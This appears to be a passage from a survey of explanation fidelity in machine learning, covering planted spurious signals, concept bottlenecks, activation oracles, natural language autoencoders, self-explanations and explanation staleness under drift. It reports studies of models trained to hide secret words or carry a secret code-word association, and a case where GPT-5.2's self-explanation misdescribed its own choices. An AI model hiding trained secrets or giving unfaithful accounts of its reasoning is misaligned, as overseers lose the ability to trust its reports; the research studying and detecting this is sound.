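An auditor may only want to know whether the model itself has a fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in image classifiers and checked whether explanations revealed them. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all the training images of one class, so that the network could learn to recognise the class by that signal. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if none of the signals switched more than 10%.

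The tests covered X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For images with the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps from four explainers with a map that highlighted only the tag. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match, scores above 0.75 are high, and two random images score well below 0.1:

| Images with the tag | Heatmaps of the faulty model | Heatmaps of the sound model |
|---|---|---|
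| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

An auditor who suspected the tag would find it highlighted in the faulty model, but often in the sound model too. For the dog photographs, the two models are nearly impossible to tell apart by their highlights. Adding the tag to some images and counting how many answers change separates the models much more clearly and requires no explainer.

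An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag might examine only images without it. On those images, three of the four explainers produced only weakly similar heatmaps for the faulty and sound models, with scores of 0.32–0.42, so the fault had changed the explanations. But an auditor normally has no sound copy of the model for comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. None of the explainers reliably revealed the blurred background, even when it was present.

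Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. When they tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it missed the blur. TCAV can only test concepts that the user thinks of.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible misleading signals and not others. The median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), were:

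| Shown alongside the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, because participants never clearly rejected the faulty model. That is fair if the test is whether explanations would have kept the model out of use. But heatmaps and concept scores lowered the median rating of the faulty model by a point without lowering that of the sound one, which suggests they gave participants some reason to doubt it. The influential training images seem only to have made participants more cautious about both models. With a warning, concept scores were the only method that led participants to reject the faulty model.

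*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues, whose results are limited to images and three families of explanation. The paper argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect misleading signals that the user doesn't know about, and proposes a way to compare all types of explainer on this task.

### Concepts that do not mean what their names suggest

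Heatmaps show which parts of an image influence a model's output, but not which features the model detects there. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models are meant to name those features. To build one, researchers freeze a trained network, convert its activations (the numbers it computes internally) into scores for named concepts such as "yellow belly", and train a new final classifier on only these scores. Even if the new classifier is as accurate as the original network, this does not by itself show that the original network recognises birds by their yellow bellies.

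Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that this doesn't follow, because meaningless concepts can do just as well. Take a network with two activations, a and b, whose output depends only on a. Suppose someone defines a "striped" score as a + 2b and a "furry" score as 3a − b, with no regard to stripes or fur. Then

(striped + 2 × furry) / 7 = (a + 2b + 6a − 2b) / 7 = a,

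so a classifier that sees only the two scores can reproduce the network's output exactly. It would appear to explain every output by stripes and fur. In general, surrogates with high agreement can hide what a model relies on.

The proof for larger networks works in the same way. If the activations vary in only m independent directions and the network's last step is linear, m random concepts are almost certainly enough for an exact reconstruction. In practice, m may be much smaller than the number of activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. As they added random concepts, accuracy rose towards that of the original network. Models with meaningful concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones.

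They then measured the concepts directly on artificial images of single objects, where the shape, colour and texture were known. They compared the trained classifier with one that took the concepts at face value, for example by classifying an object as a red striped square only if the scores for "red", "striped" and "square" said so:

| How the concepts were learned | Concepts correct | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, concepts at face value |
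|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, same type of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Correct labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

In the last three rows, existing image models labelled the concepts automatically, a common way to save labour. The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every row, even when the concepts were almost worthless. Guessing would have been right about 3% of the time. Grounding DINO's 85% is high only because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a labeller that rarely detects anything is usually right. A surrogate that approves every loan applicant gets high agreement for the same reason.

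Random labelling errors did little damage because they cancelled out in training. Systematic errors, such as reporting a boat whenever there is water, don't cancel out, so Schmalwasser and colleagues propose checking how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the network's activations. Grounding DINO scored best of the three image models on this measure, with an average correlation of 0.142 against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, even though its concepts did by far the worst at face value. Low correlation is evidently not enough when the errors are large, and the theory Schmalwasser and colleagues present also requires looking at the size of the errors.

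Their check for unsuitable training images is more promising. It trains a classifier to tell the images used to learn the concepts from the images in the task. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the more concept errors there were on the task, with a correlation above 0.9. The check doesn't require concept labels for the task, but so far the evidence for this correlation comes from the artificial images.

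### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation that isn't fully faithful may still be worth having if it helps people make better decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) measures this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information.

Suppose the task is to predict the loan model's answer for a random applicant. Someone who knows nothing about the applicant does best by always guessing "refuse", which is right 56% of the time. The ideal decision-maker, given the ten facts, is right every time, so an explanation can add at most 44 percentage points for someone who would otherwise only guess. If people who see the ten facts are already right 70% of the time, and each of their answers is more often right than wrong, at most 30 points remain. An explanation that raises their accuracy to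 80% achieves a third of the possible improvement. Without such a benchmark, readers can't tell whether a small improvement means that the explanation was poor or that there was little left to gain.

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who already sees the facts and the model's output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, for much the same reason as in the data processing inequality. On this view, explanations help people only because people don't make full use of what they already see. But the ideal decision-maker also knows the exact probability of every outcome for every combination of facts, while real people don't and may learn some of those probabilities from a model.

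Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier trials of AI-assisted judgment. In a trial by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Their unaided judgments captured only about a fifth of the ideal decision-maker's advantage over guessing, which was roughly 50 points. All three types of explanation improved their accuracy:

| Shown with the hotel review | Gain in accuracy, in points | 95% confidence interval |
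|---|---|---|
| LIME heatmap | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Random heatmap | 7 | 3 to 10 |

This is a clear benefit, but it doesn't establish that fidelity was the cause. Random heatmaps, which highlighted words without regard to the model, produced most of the gain. If the groups were independent, the 3-point difference between LIME and random heatmaps is small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. Even with LIME, participants remained far below the benchmark, although the benchmark is an estimate that depends on how one groups similar reviews.

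In the other trial, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Four types of explanation, including some written by experts, changed accuracy by between 0 and 1 point for books and between −2 and 0 points for beer. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgments did not already reflect. Guo and colleagues suggest running a pilot without explanations first, because researchers could have used one to predict this result.

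The disappointing trial seems to be more typical. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions. Adebayo and colleagues describe a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), which found that attributions for images were no more effective than showing people similar training images.

Neither trial that Guo and colleagues re-analysed measured whether participants could predict the model's answers, which would be a more direct test of what people learn about a model. Someone might get better at spotting fake reviews by using highlighted words and still not know when the model will be wrong.

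Guo and colleagues also constructed a task about the model itself. They trained two language classifiers, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without, and the task was to tell from an explanation which was which. The explanation listed up to five internal features that most influenced an output. The judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for human auditors, who might do better or worse. Three features contained nearly all the information the ideal decision-maker could use, but the judge's accuracy rose by only 2 points with three features and 4 points with five, so it left most of the available information unused.

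## Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain other models, including the inner workings of other language models, in prose, which most people prefer to a table of scores. They have also learned a lot about loans, diseases and how models usually behave. An explanation can therefore be correct because it draws on the model being explained (the target), or because the language model guessed correctly from what it had already learned.

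| Arrangement | What the explainer receives | Where outside knowledge can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Retelling an attribution | The scores, the case and usually a description of the task | The writer's general knowledge and any documents it can look up |
| Describing another model's inner activity | Some of the target's activations and a question | The explainer's own stored facts, combined with any input text it can recover |
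| Explaining its own output | The question and its own answer, sometimes with its reasoning | General knowledge of what usually matters in such cases |

### The no-access control

To separate good guesses from information about the target, a tester can run the explainer twice. In one run it has its normal access to the target. In the other it gets only the text that the target read. If A₁ is its score with access and A₀ its score without, the gain is

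G = A₁ − A₀.

If the gain is zero, even a very high score is no evidence that the explanation carries anything from the target.

Here is an invented example. Maria's bank switches to a language model that reads applications as letters, and someone has secretly trained this model to associate a code word with each branch. An auditor asks an explainer 100 questions of each of three types:

| Invented question | Right with access | Right without access | Gain |
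|---|---|---|---|
| Does this applicant own a home? | 90 | 91 | −1 |
| Will the model refuse this applicant? | 74 | 70 | 4 |
| What is the code word for this applicant's branch? | 30 | 5 | 25 |

The 90 is less impressive than it looks because the letter contains the answer. The 30 is much better evidence because nothing in the letter reveals the code word. The gain of 4 may be luck. If access turned eight wrong answers right and four right answers wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 39% of the time.

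The two runs should differ only in access. If the explainer has learned to answer briefly in one run but gives long, unfocused answers in the other, part of the gain comes from brevity. The gain also depends on how capable the explainer is without access, since a stronger explainer might get 80 refusals right from the letters alone. A gain of zero doesn't prove that the explainer made no use of the target, because it may have recovered the letter from the activations and answered from that.

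### Retelling scores in prose

By the data processing inequality, a retelling that uses only the scores can't contain more information about the model than the scores do. It can still make them easier to use, and it is fairly easy to check. In *How good is my story?* (2024), one language model writes a narrative from a table of SHAP values, and another extracts the narrative's claims for comparison with the table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds a correction step. Its checker extracts each feature's rank, sign and value and lists the mismatches, and a critic turns these into instructions for the writer. If a narrative claimed that Maria's low income had helped her, the checker would list the mismatch with the score of −0.32 in the table, and the critic would instruct the writer to change the sign.

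These checks compare the narrative with the table, so they don't catch errors in the table. They are still needed because language models don't always copy faithfully. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) cites earlier evidence that these models may flip the sign of SHAP values that seem counterintuitive. If a language model "corrected" the negative score for being married for John, the simulated loan applicant described earlier, the narrative would describe the world more accurately but hide the network's mistake.

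The same paper detects outside knowledge by checking whether narratives mention protected attributes. The predictive model's training data left out these attributes, so they never have a SHAP value, and the language model must have added any mention of them.

Readers may well prefer a written narrative to raw SHAP output. In *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, narratives that drew on retrieved documents scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, against 0.558 for the raw SHAP output. The gap was largest for how well the explanation made sense (0.793 against 0.270). The narratives covered about 94% of the SHAP weight. The higher score shows that the text is easier to make sense of, but some of that ease may come from medical context that played no part in the prediction. A no-access control would also help here. The tester could give the language model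 the patient's data and the prediction without the SHAP scores, then measure how much worse it ranked the features.

### Describing a model's activations

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe what single neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 responded to. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activity. Newer explainers take the activations directly as input.

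*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes one design, in which a copy of the target model, called the oracle, is trained to answer questions about the target's activations. The target reads a text, and a program copies its activations from one layer. The oracle then receives a question preceded by placeholder symbols. After the oracle's second layer, the program scales each copied activation to the magnitude of the oracle's own activation at one placeholder and adds the two together. The oracle then writes its answer. It was trained on about a million examples, with tasks such as answering questions about the target's instructions and guessing the words before or after a passage.

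Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, applied the no-access control to two earlier explainers, Patchscopes, which needs no training, and LIT, which does. The questions came from a standard benchmark and asked, for example, which currency a country uses. Average accuracy over six types of question was:

| | Llama 3.1, 8B | Ministral, 8B |
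|---|---|---|
| LIT, with activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, with activations | 38% | 27% |
| The same language model, text only | 64% | 68% |

Access to the activations added nothing on average. To find out what the activations contained, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input text from them. Llama also averaged 64% when it answered from the reconstructed text alone. An explainer could therefore do well on this benchmark by recovering the question from the activations and answering it from its own memory.

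Their next test used facts that only the target could supply. They trained the target on biographies of invented people and prompted it about them. In the first version, names fitted stereotypes about nationality, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time, against 36% for the text-only model. After they shuffled the biographies so that names no longer hinted at the country, LIT scored 3% and the text-only model 2%. The 36-point gain in the first version must therefore have come largely from associations that the explainer already had, probably helped by its tendency to give short answers. When the foods, sports and countries were also invented, every method scored zero.

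They also reversed the roles and trained only the explainer on the invented people. A faithful explainer should fail here, because the target contains no information about those people. The explainers still gave the "right" answer 12–50% of the time, depending on the question. Guessing accounts for some of this, since each question had ten or fewer possible answers, but an auditor would have mistaken the explainer's own facts for the target's.

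### Results in which access helped

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that reading activations can beat reading the conversation only where the activations contain information that the conversation doesn't. Secrets planted by training are the clearest case. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the models' internals. Its training data included no activations from models with secrets.

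They also repeated the test with shuffled biographies. Their oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained explainers. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Broader training seems to have helped the open models' oracles, since accuracy rose as the researchers added more kinds of training examples. But the fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people, so asking them directly would have worked much better, though reading activations is more attractive when the target model won't answer.

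Access to a model's activations can also help when no secret has been planted in the model. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked oracles why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 for correctness when it had activations from the last 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and 1.26 when it had only the final activation. The score of 2.10 was higher than the target model's own score when it was given the same question and the full text.

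Oracles still often invent details. As one remedy, Bauer and colleagues asked the same question ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight replies agreed. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of cases with an answer.

### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

Natural language autoencoders have a built-in measure of fidelity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation h in words and another to rebuild h from the description alone. Training rewards both models for reducing the squared distance between h and the rebuilt version. The R² of the rebuilt activations was 0.3–0.4 after a first stage of training on text summaries and later reached 0.6–0.8.

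A high reconstruction score doesn't show that a description contains information beyond the input text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that a description copied word for word from the input could produce nearly the right activation, because the rebuilding model consists of the target's own early layers with some extra training. They also found that better reconstruction doesn't always make descriptions more useful. All their measures of usefulness improved over the first 100 rounds of training. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing which technique a model had used on a maths problem and when a book was written.

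Keeping the text fixed and changing the model gives better evidence that descriptions draw on the target model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three copies of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, read the same text. A describer trained only on the original model gave three different answers, and because the text was identical, the differences had to come from the copies.

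*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests descriptions of a vector that no single text produced. The researchers combined activations from three words of an analogy and checked whether the description named the missing fourth. It did in up to 87% of cases, and their controls suggest that the describer didn't derive the fourth word from just one of the other three. At some positions, however, the smaller models' results depended partly on the third word.

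Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a description of a model's activation refers to something that affects the output. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and steered the model in the direction of the difference. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time. The test would be more convincing with a comparison that used text written without access to the activation, because two other texts that differed only in rabbits and mice might have had a similar effect.

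The most persuasive example is a fault that nobody planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker of English. This hypothesis led the researchers to training examples that supported it, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Checking the data is necessary because descriptions often contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions, even when they get the general theme right.

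### Who gains from a description

How much a description adds depends on the reader. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, it was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did much better from the text alone, so the text already contained the clues, and the descriptions made them usable for the weaker model.

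This may partly explain why strong readers gained nothing in the experiments that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected odd behaviours from real conversations and changed the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma misstated the range of a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Opus 4.8 then had to predict from the transcript whether a given change would alter the behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into labelled features.

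None of the three tools improved its predictions for either target model, and replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference. The tools changed some answers but misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

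This result matters more for everyday explanations than the success with secret words, because people who ask why a model did something usually have the transcript already and want to know what would have changed the outcome. There might still be a benefit on different tasks or for a weaker reader.

### Models that explain themselves

When a language model explains its own answer, a natural test is whether the explanation helps someone predict its answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them from data on health, income and employment. The cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features. Five other language models saw the target's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once with the explanation and once without. The measure was

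(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₁ is now the accuracy with the explanation and A₀ the accuracy without it. Like the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, it shows how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores between 11.0% and 36.5%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test with both people and language models. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

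But this gain shows only that the explanation is useful, because any sensible account of heart disease might help to predict how a model diagnoses it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from another company or family that had given the same answer:

| Target's family | Its own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
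| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The differences are small but statistically clear in all five families. An outside explainer's explanation gave about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what makes self-explanations useful doesn't require access to the target. Mayne and colleagues go too far in concluding that the remaining benefit can't be derived from the target's inputs and outputs. The outside explainers worked from one case and one answer, and an explainer who could run the target on more cases might have matched the self-explanations.

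For 6–15% of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. It chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped, so its explanation, though clear and plausible, was wrong about its own behaviour.

### Training models to explain themselves

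Self-explanations can improve with training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, taught models to predict the results of experiments on Qwen3-8B. One experiment replaced some of its activations, and the other removed a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question. A prediction had to state both whether the output would change and what it would be:

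| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The 25-point advantage for removed hints is among the clearest evidence that access to the target improves an explanation. The advantage may arise because a copy of Qwen can answer the question itself without the hint, which is close to running the experiment, while Llama has to predict what another model would do.

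Part of a model's advantage in explaining its own activations seems to come from their already being in its format. In a third task, models described features inside a target model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its close relative Llama-3-8B did as well as the target itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, particularly on ordinary activations, where it scored 12.6 and the target scored 49.7. Its score rose to 33.8 when Li, Guo and colleagues first taught it to convert the target's activations into its own format.

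Success with hints may not carry over to other questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 points with hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. They instead trained models on their own experiments with real conversations, and the models became better at predicting the effects of removing hints and of changing prompts from a new source. Training models to give open-ended explanations produced weaker and mixed results. Such explanations would be more valuable because they could point to a cause that people hadn't considered, whereas anyone who can run the model can already test a change they have thought of.

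## How explanations go out of date and what upkeep costs

Maria's explanation describes the model the bank used to refuse her application. If the bank retrains that model next month, the explanation will still correctly describe the refusal, but it may be wrong about the model the bank uses for her next application. An explanation is stale if it was correct for an earlier version of a model but not for the current one. A bank that only has to justify past decisions can keep each old version of the model along with its explanations. Upkeep matters when people use an old explanation as advice or to describe the current model.

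### Retraining, data drift and concept drift

Retraining changes the model, so it can put any kind of explanation out of date. Data drift is a change in the inputs the model receives, and concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to the right answer. Either may lead a bank to retrain, but only data drift can reduce an explanation's fidelity while the model stays the same.

If the share of applicants with a guarantor falls from one in two to one in ten, the exact score for Maria's missing guarantor shrinks from −0.32 to −0.06, although a guarantor would still reverse her refusal. Data drift can also make a surrogate more faithful. After the same fall, the two-split tree that uses only income and payment record matches the model for 96% of applicants instead of 81%, because fewer people qualify through savings and a guarantor. If nine in ten applicants had guarantors, the tree would match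 for only 66%.

Now suppose the mix of applicants stays the same, but people with guarantors start to default more often. The model gives the same answers as before, so every explanation of it is as faithful as it was. The model becomes less accurate, and so does any statement about borrowers that someone added to the explanation, such as a repayment rate.

Advice based on a counterfactual explanation can fail even if the model does not change and the counterfactual remains true. For example, a lender's model might approve anyone whose income exceeds their debt repayments by at least £40,000. An applicant with an income of £50,000 and repayments of £15,000 is refused and told that another £5,000 of income would have been enough. A year later she earns £55,000, but higher interest rates have raised her repayments to £18,000, and the model refuses her again.

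De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, analyse this problem for a fixed classifier. They prove that if people's circumstances vary without a trend, the best advice for a group of similar people stays the best over time. With a trend, the change a person needs can grow the longer they take to make it. A safety margin only delays the failure, because for any margin, some trend eventually exceeds it. In their simulations, existing methods for robust advice failed more often as the trend got stronger.

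For a linear model, one can bound the effects of retraining and drift together. If the model has d features, and no weight or feature value is larger than k in size, then

change in score ≤ k√d · (‖β′ − β‖ + ‖x′ − x‖),

where ‖β′ − β‖ is the distance that retraining moves the weights and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance that the applicant's features move. De Toni and colleagues' theorem omits the factor k√d from the second term, which makes it false as printed, but their next corollary includes it.

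One remedy is to forecast what an applicant's features might be at a chosen date and search for one action that would work across the forecasts. This needs a good forecasting model and a separate calculation for each date. Recomputing the advice later is no substitute, because the new advice also takes time to carry out.

### Fraud explanations over four later periods

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested explanations on about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud data set. The detector was an Isolation Forest, which divides the data with random splits and treats a transaction as suspicious if it takes few splits to separate it from the rest. The explainer, ExIFFI, scored each feature by its role in those splits. Ozechi trained one detector on the earliest 60% of the transactions and left it fixed, then divided the remaining transactions into four consecutive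 windows and trained another detector on each.

Ozechi measured fidelity with a version of the feature-removal tests described earlier. He replaced the five highest-scoring of the 376 features with their median values from the training period, then recorded how much the detector's suspicion score changed. For the fixed detector, the change shrank from 3.49% in the first window to 3.17% in the last, a relative fall of 9%. For the retrained detectors, the fall was 4–11%. Data drift caused these declines rather than staleness, because the explanations were newly generated for the later transactions.

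The test of staleness applied the fixed detector's explanations to newer detectors. For this comparison, Ozechi retrained on all the data accumulated up to each window, although the methods section describes training on single windows. The changes in the newer detector's score were:

| Window | Its own explanation | The old detector's explanation | Five random features | Old as a share of new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
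| 1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.19% | 75% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.19% | 72% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.19% | 77% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.21% | 72% |

The old explanations had lost about a quarter of their effect but were still far better than random choices. The loss was already there in the first window and didn't grow, so the drift may not have caused it. Two Isolation Forests grown from the same data would also differ somewhat, because their splits are random. Comparing such a pair would show how much of the loss comes from chance.

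Ozechi attributes the results to data drift alone, because two tests found no concept drift. In one, a classifier trained on the early fraud labels did about as well in every later window. In the other, adding the fraud labels didn't help a classifier distinguish early transactions from late ones. Yet between the first window and the last, the detectors lost 45–49% of their area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well they find fraud without too many false alarms.

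The fraud rate dropped from 4.32% to 3.75%, which explains only a small part of this fall. If a detector had still flagged the same shares of fraudulent and honest transactions at every threshold, its precision would have fallen by at most 14%. The rest of the fall doesn't prove concept drift, because an Isolation Forest flags unusual transactions and will do worse if honest customers start to behave unusually, even if every type of transaction is as risky as before.

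The two tests are also too weak to show that there was no concept drift, though Ozechi can fairly claim to have detected none. The first would miss any change that left the ranking of transactions by risk intact, such as every transaction becoming half as likely to be fraudulent. The second measured accuracy on data in which only about 4% of transactions are fraudulent, so even if the labels had let the classifier date every fraud correctly, its accuracy would have risen only from about 69% to 70%.

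A change in the fraud labels alone couldn't have affected the detectors, their explanations or the fidelity results, because an Isolation Forest doesn't use labels. For the same reason, the study is a poor guide to how explanations go out of date for models that learn from labels, as most credit-scoring models do.

Ozechi concludes that fidelity needs its own monitoring. The fixed detector is weak evidence for this, since its detection and fidelity declined together. The detectors retrained on single windows are stronger evidence. They found fraud somewhat better than the fixed one, so a team that watched only detection could see an improvement as its old explanations became less faithful.

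### Counterfactuals after retraining

A counterfactual can fail completely when the model changes. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, computed counterfactuals for models trained on one set of real records, then retrained the models on a later or corrected set. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that no longer worked when they used the method of Wachter and colleagues, which looks for the smallest change:

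| Model | Bail records, 1978 then 1980 | German credit records, before and after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 4% |
| Random forest | 1% | 37% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 24% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 91% | No counterfactuals found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 0% |

Accuracy did not predict these failures. On the bail records, both neural networks were 99% accurate before and after retraining, but retraining invalidated nearly all of one network's counterfactuals and almost none of the other's. A low failure rate doesn't prove that a method is reliable either, because a new model that approved everyone would leave every counterfactual valid. Rawal and colleagues also report failure rates of 30–100% when the data changed from school records in Jordan to school records in Kuwait. That test was small, with about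 125 pupils in each country, and switching countries is not much like a routine update.

Counterfactuals fail easily because explainers usually look for the smallest change that alters the decision, which ends just past the model's boundary. Rawal and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions, counterfactuals that require smaller changes are more likely to fail. If the distances past the boundary follow an exponential distribution with average a, and the boundary moves by δ against the applicants, the share that fails is 1 − e^(−δ/a). For example, if the recommended incomes are on average £1,000 above a bank's threshold, raising the threshold by £500 would invalidate 39% of them, and raising it by £2,000 would invalidate 86%.

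Retraining after data drift can be enough to move the decision boundary. In one of their simulations, the average applicant changed but the rule for the right answer stayed the same. All the models were over 99% accurate, but retraining invalidated many counterfactuals when the average moved in one direction and few when it moved in the other.

Several methods try to produce counterfactuals that remain valid after such changes. According to the survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), researchers typically define a model change as altered parameters within the same architecture, and often assume the alterations are small. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested whether methods built for one kind of change also work for others. They trained five neural networks on each of four data sets, then made 200 changed versions of each network,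 25 for each of eight kinds of change. Small random changes to the parameters altered 0.95% of the networks' test predictions, while retraining on a resampled data set altered 4.9%.

These percentages look harmless, but many more counterfactuals failed. On HELOC, a data set about home-equity credit, the results averaged over all eight kinds of change were:

| Method | Still valid | Distance from the original case |
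|---|---|---|
| Smallest change (Wachter and colleagues) | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest training case with the desired answer | 83% | 0.86 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 1.37 |

RobX looks for a counterfactual whose neighbours also get the desired answer. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) introduces BetaRCE and calls a counterfactual δ-robust if it still gets the desired answer after a random retraining with probability at least δ. BetaRCE needs a set of retrained models to estimate that probability, and this benchmark uses 32.

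The robust methods typically took under a tenth of a second per request, not counting the time to train BetaRCE's 32 models. The larger burden falls on applicants, because the robust counterfactuals in the table require at least twice as much change as the smallest counterfactual. A bank could avoid updating its advice by giving everyone harder advice at the start, but applicants would then have to do more to follow it.

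Guarantees against small parameter changes gave little protection against retraining. On a breast cancer data set, one method with such a guarantee, APΔS, kept 94% of its counterfactuals valid after small parameter changes but only 11% after the same network was retrained from a new random start. This is consistent with the guarantee, which never covered retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba recommend that anyone who claims robustness first state which kind of change the claim covers.

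### Attributions from equally accurate models

Retraining a model can change its attributions a great deal while hardly affecting its accuracy. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained 500 neural networks on each of several tabular data sets, changing only the random starting values. They used gradients to find the five features most important to each network's prediction for the same person.

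On German credit data, two networks trained from different starting values shared an average of only 1.35 of the top five features in their explanations of the same applicant. One network's explanations of two different applicants shared 1.0, so the overlap was only slightly higher when the applicant was the same. On a larger set of Taiwanese credit data, the two figures were 3.8 and 2.8. Leaving out a single training record instead of changing the starting values had a smaller effect, but on the German data the networks still shared only about half of their top five features.

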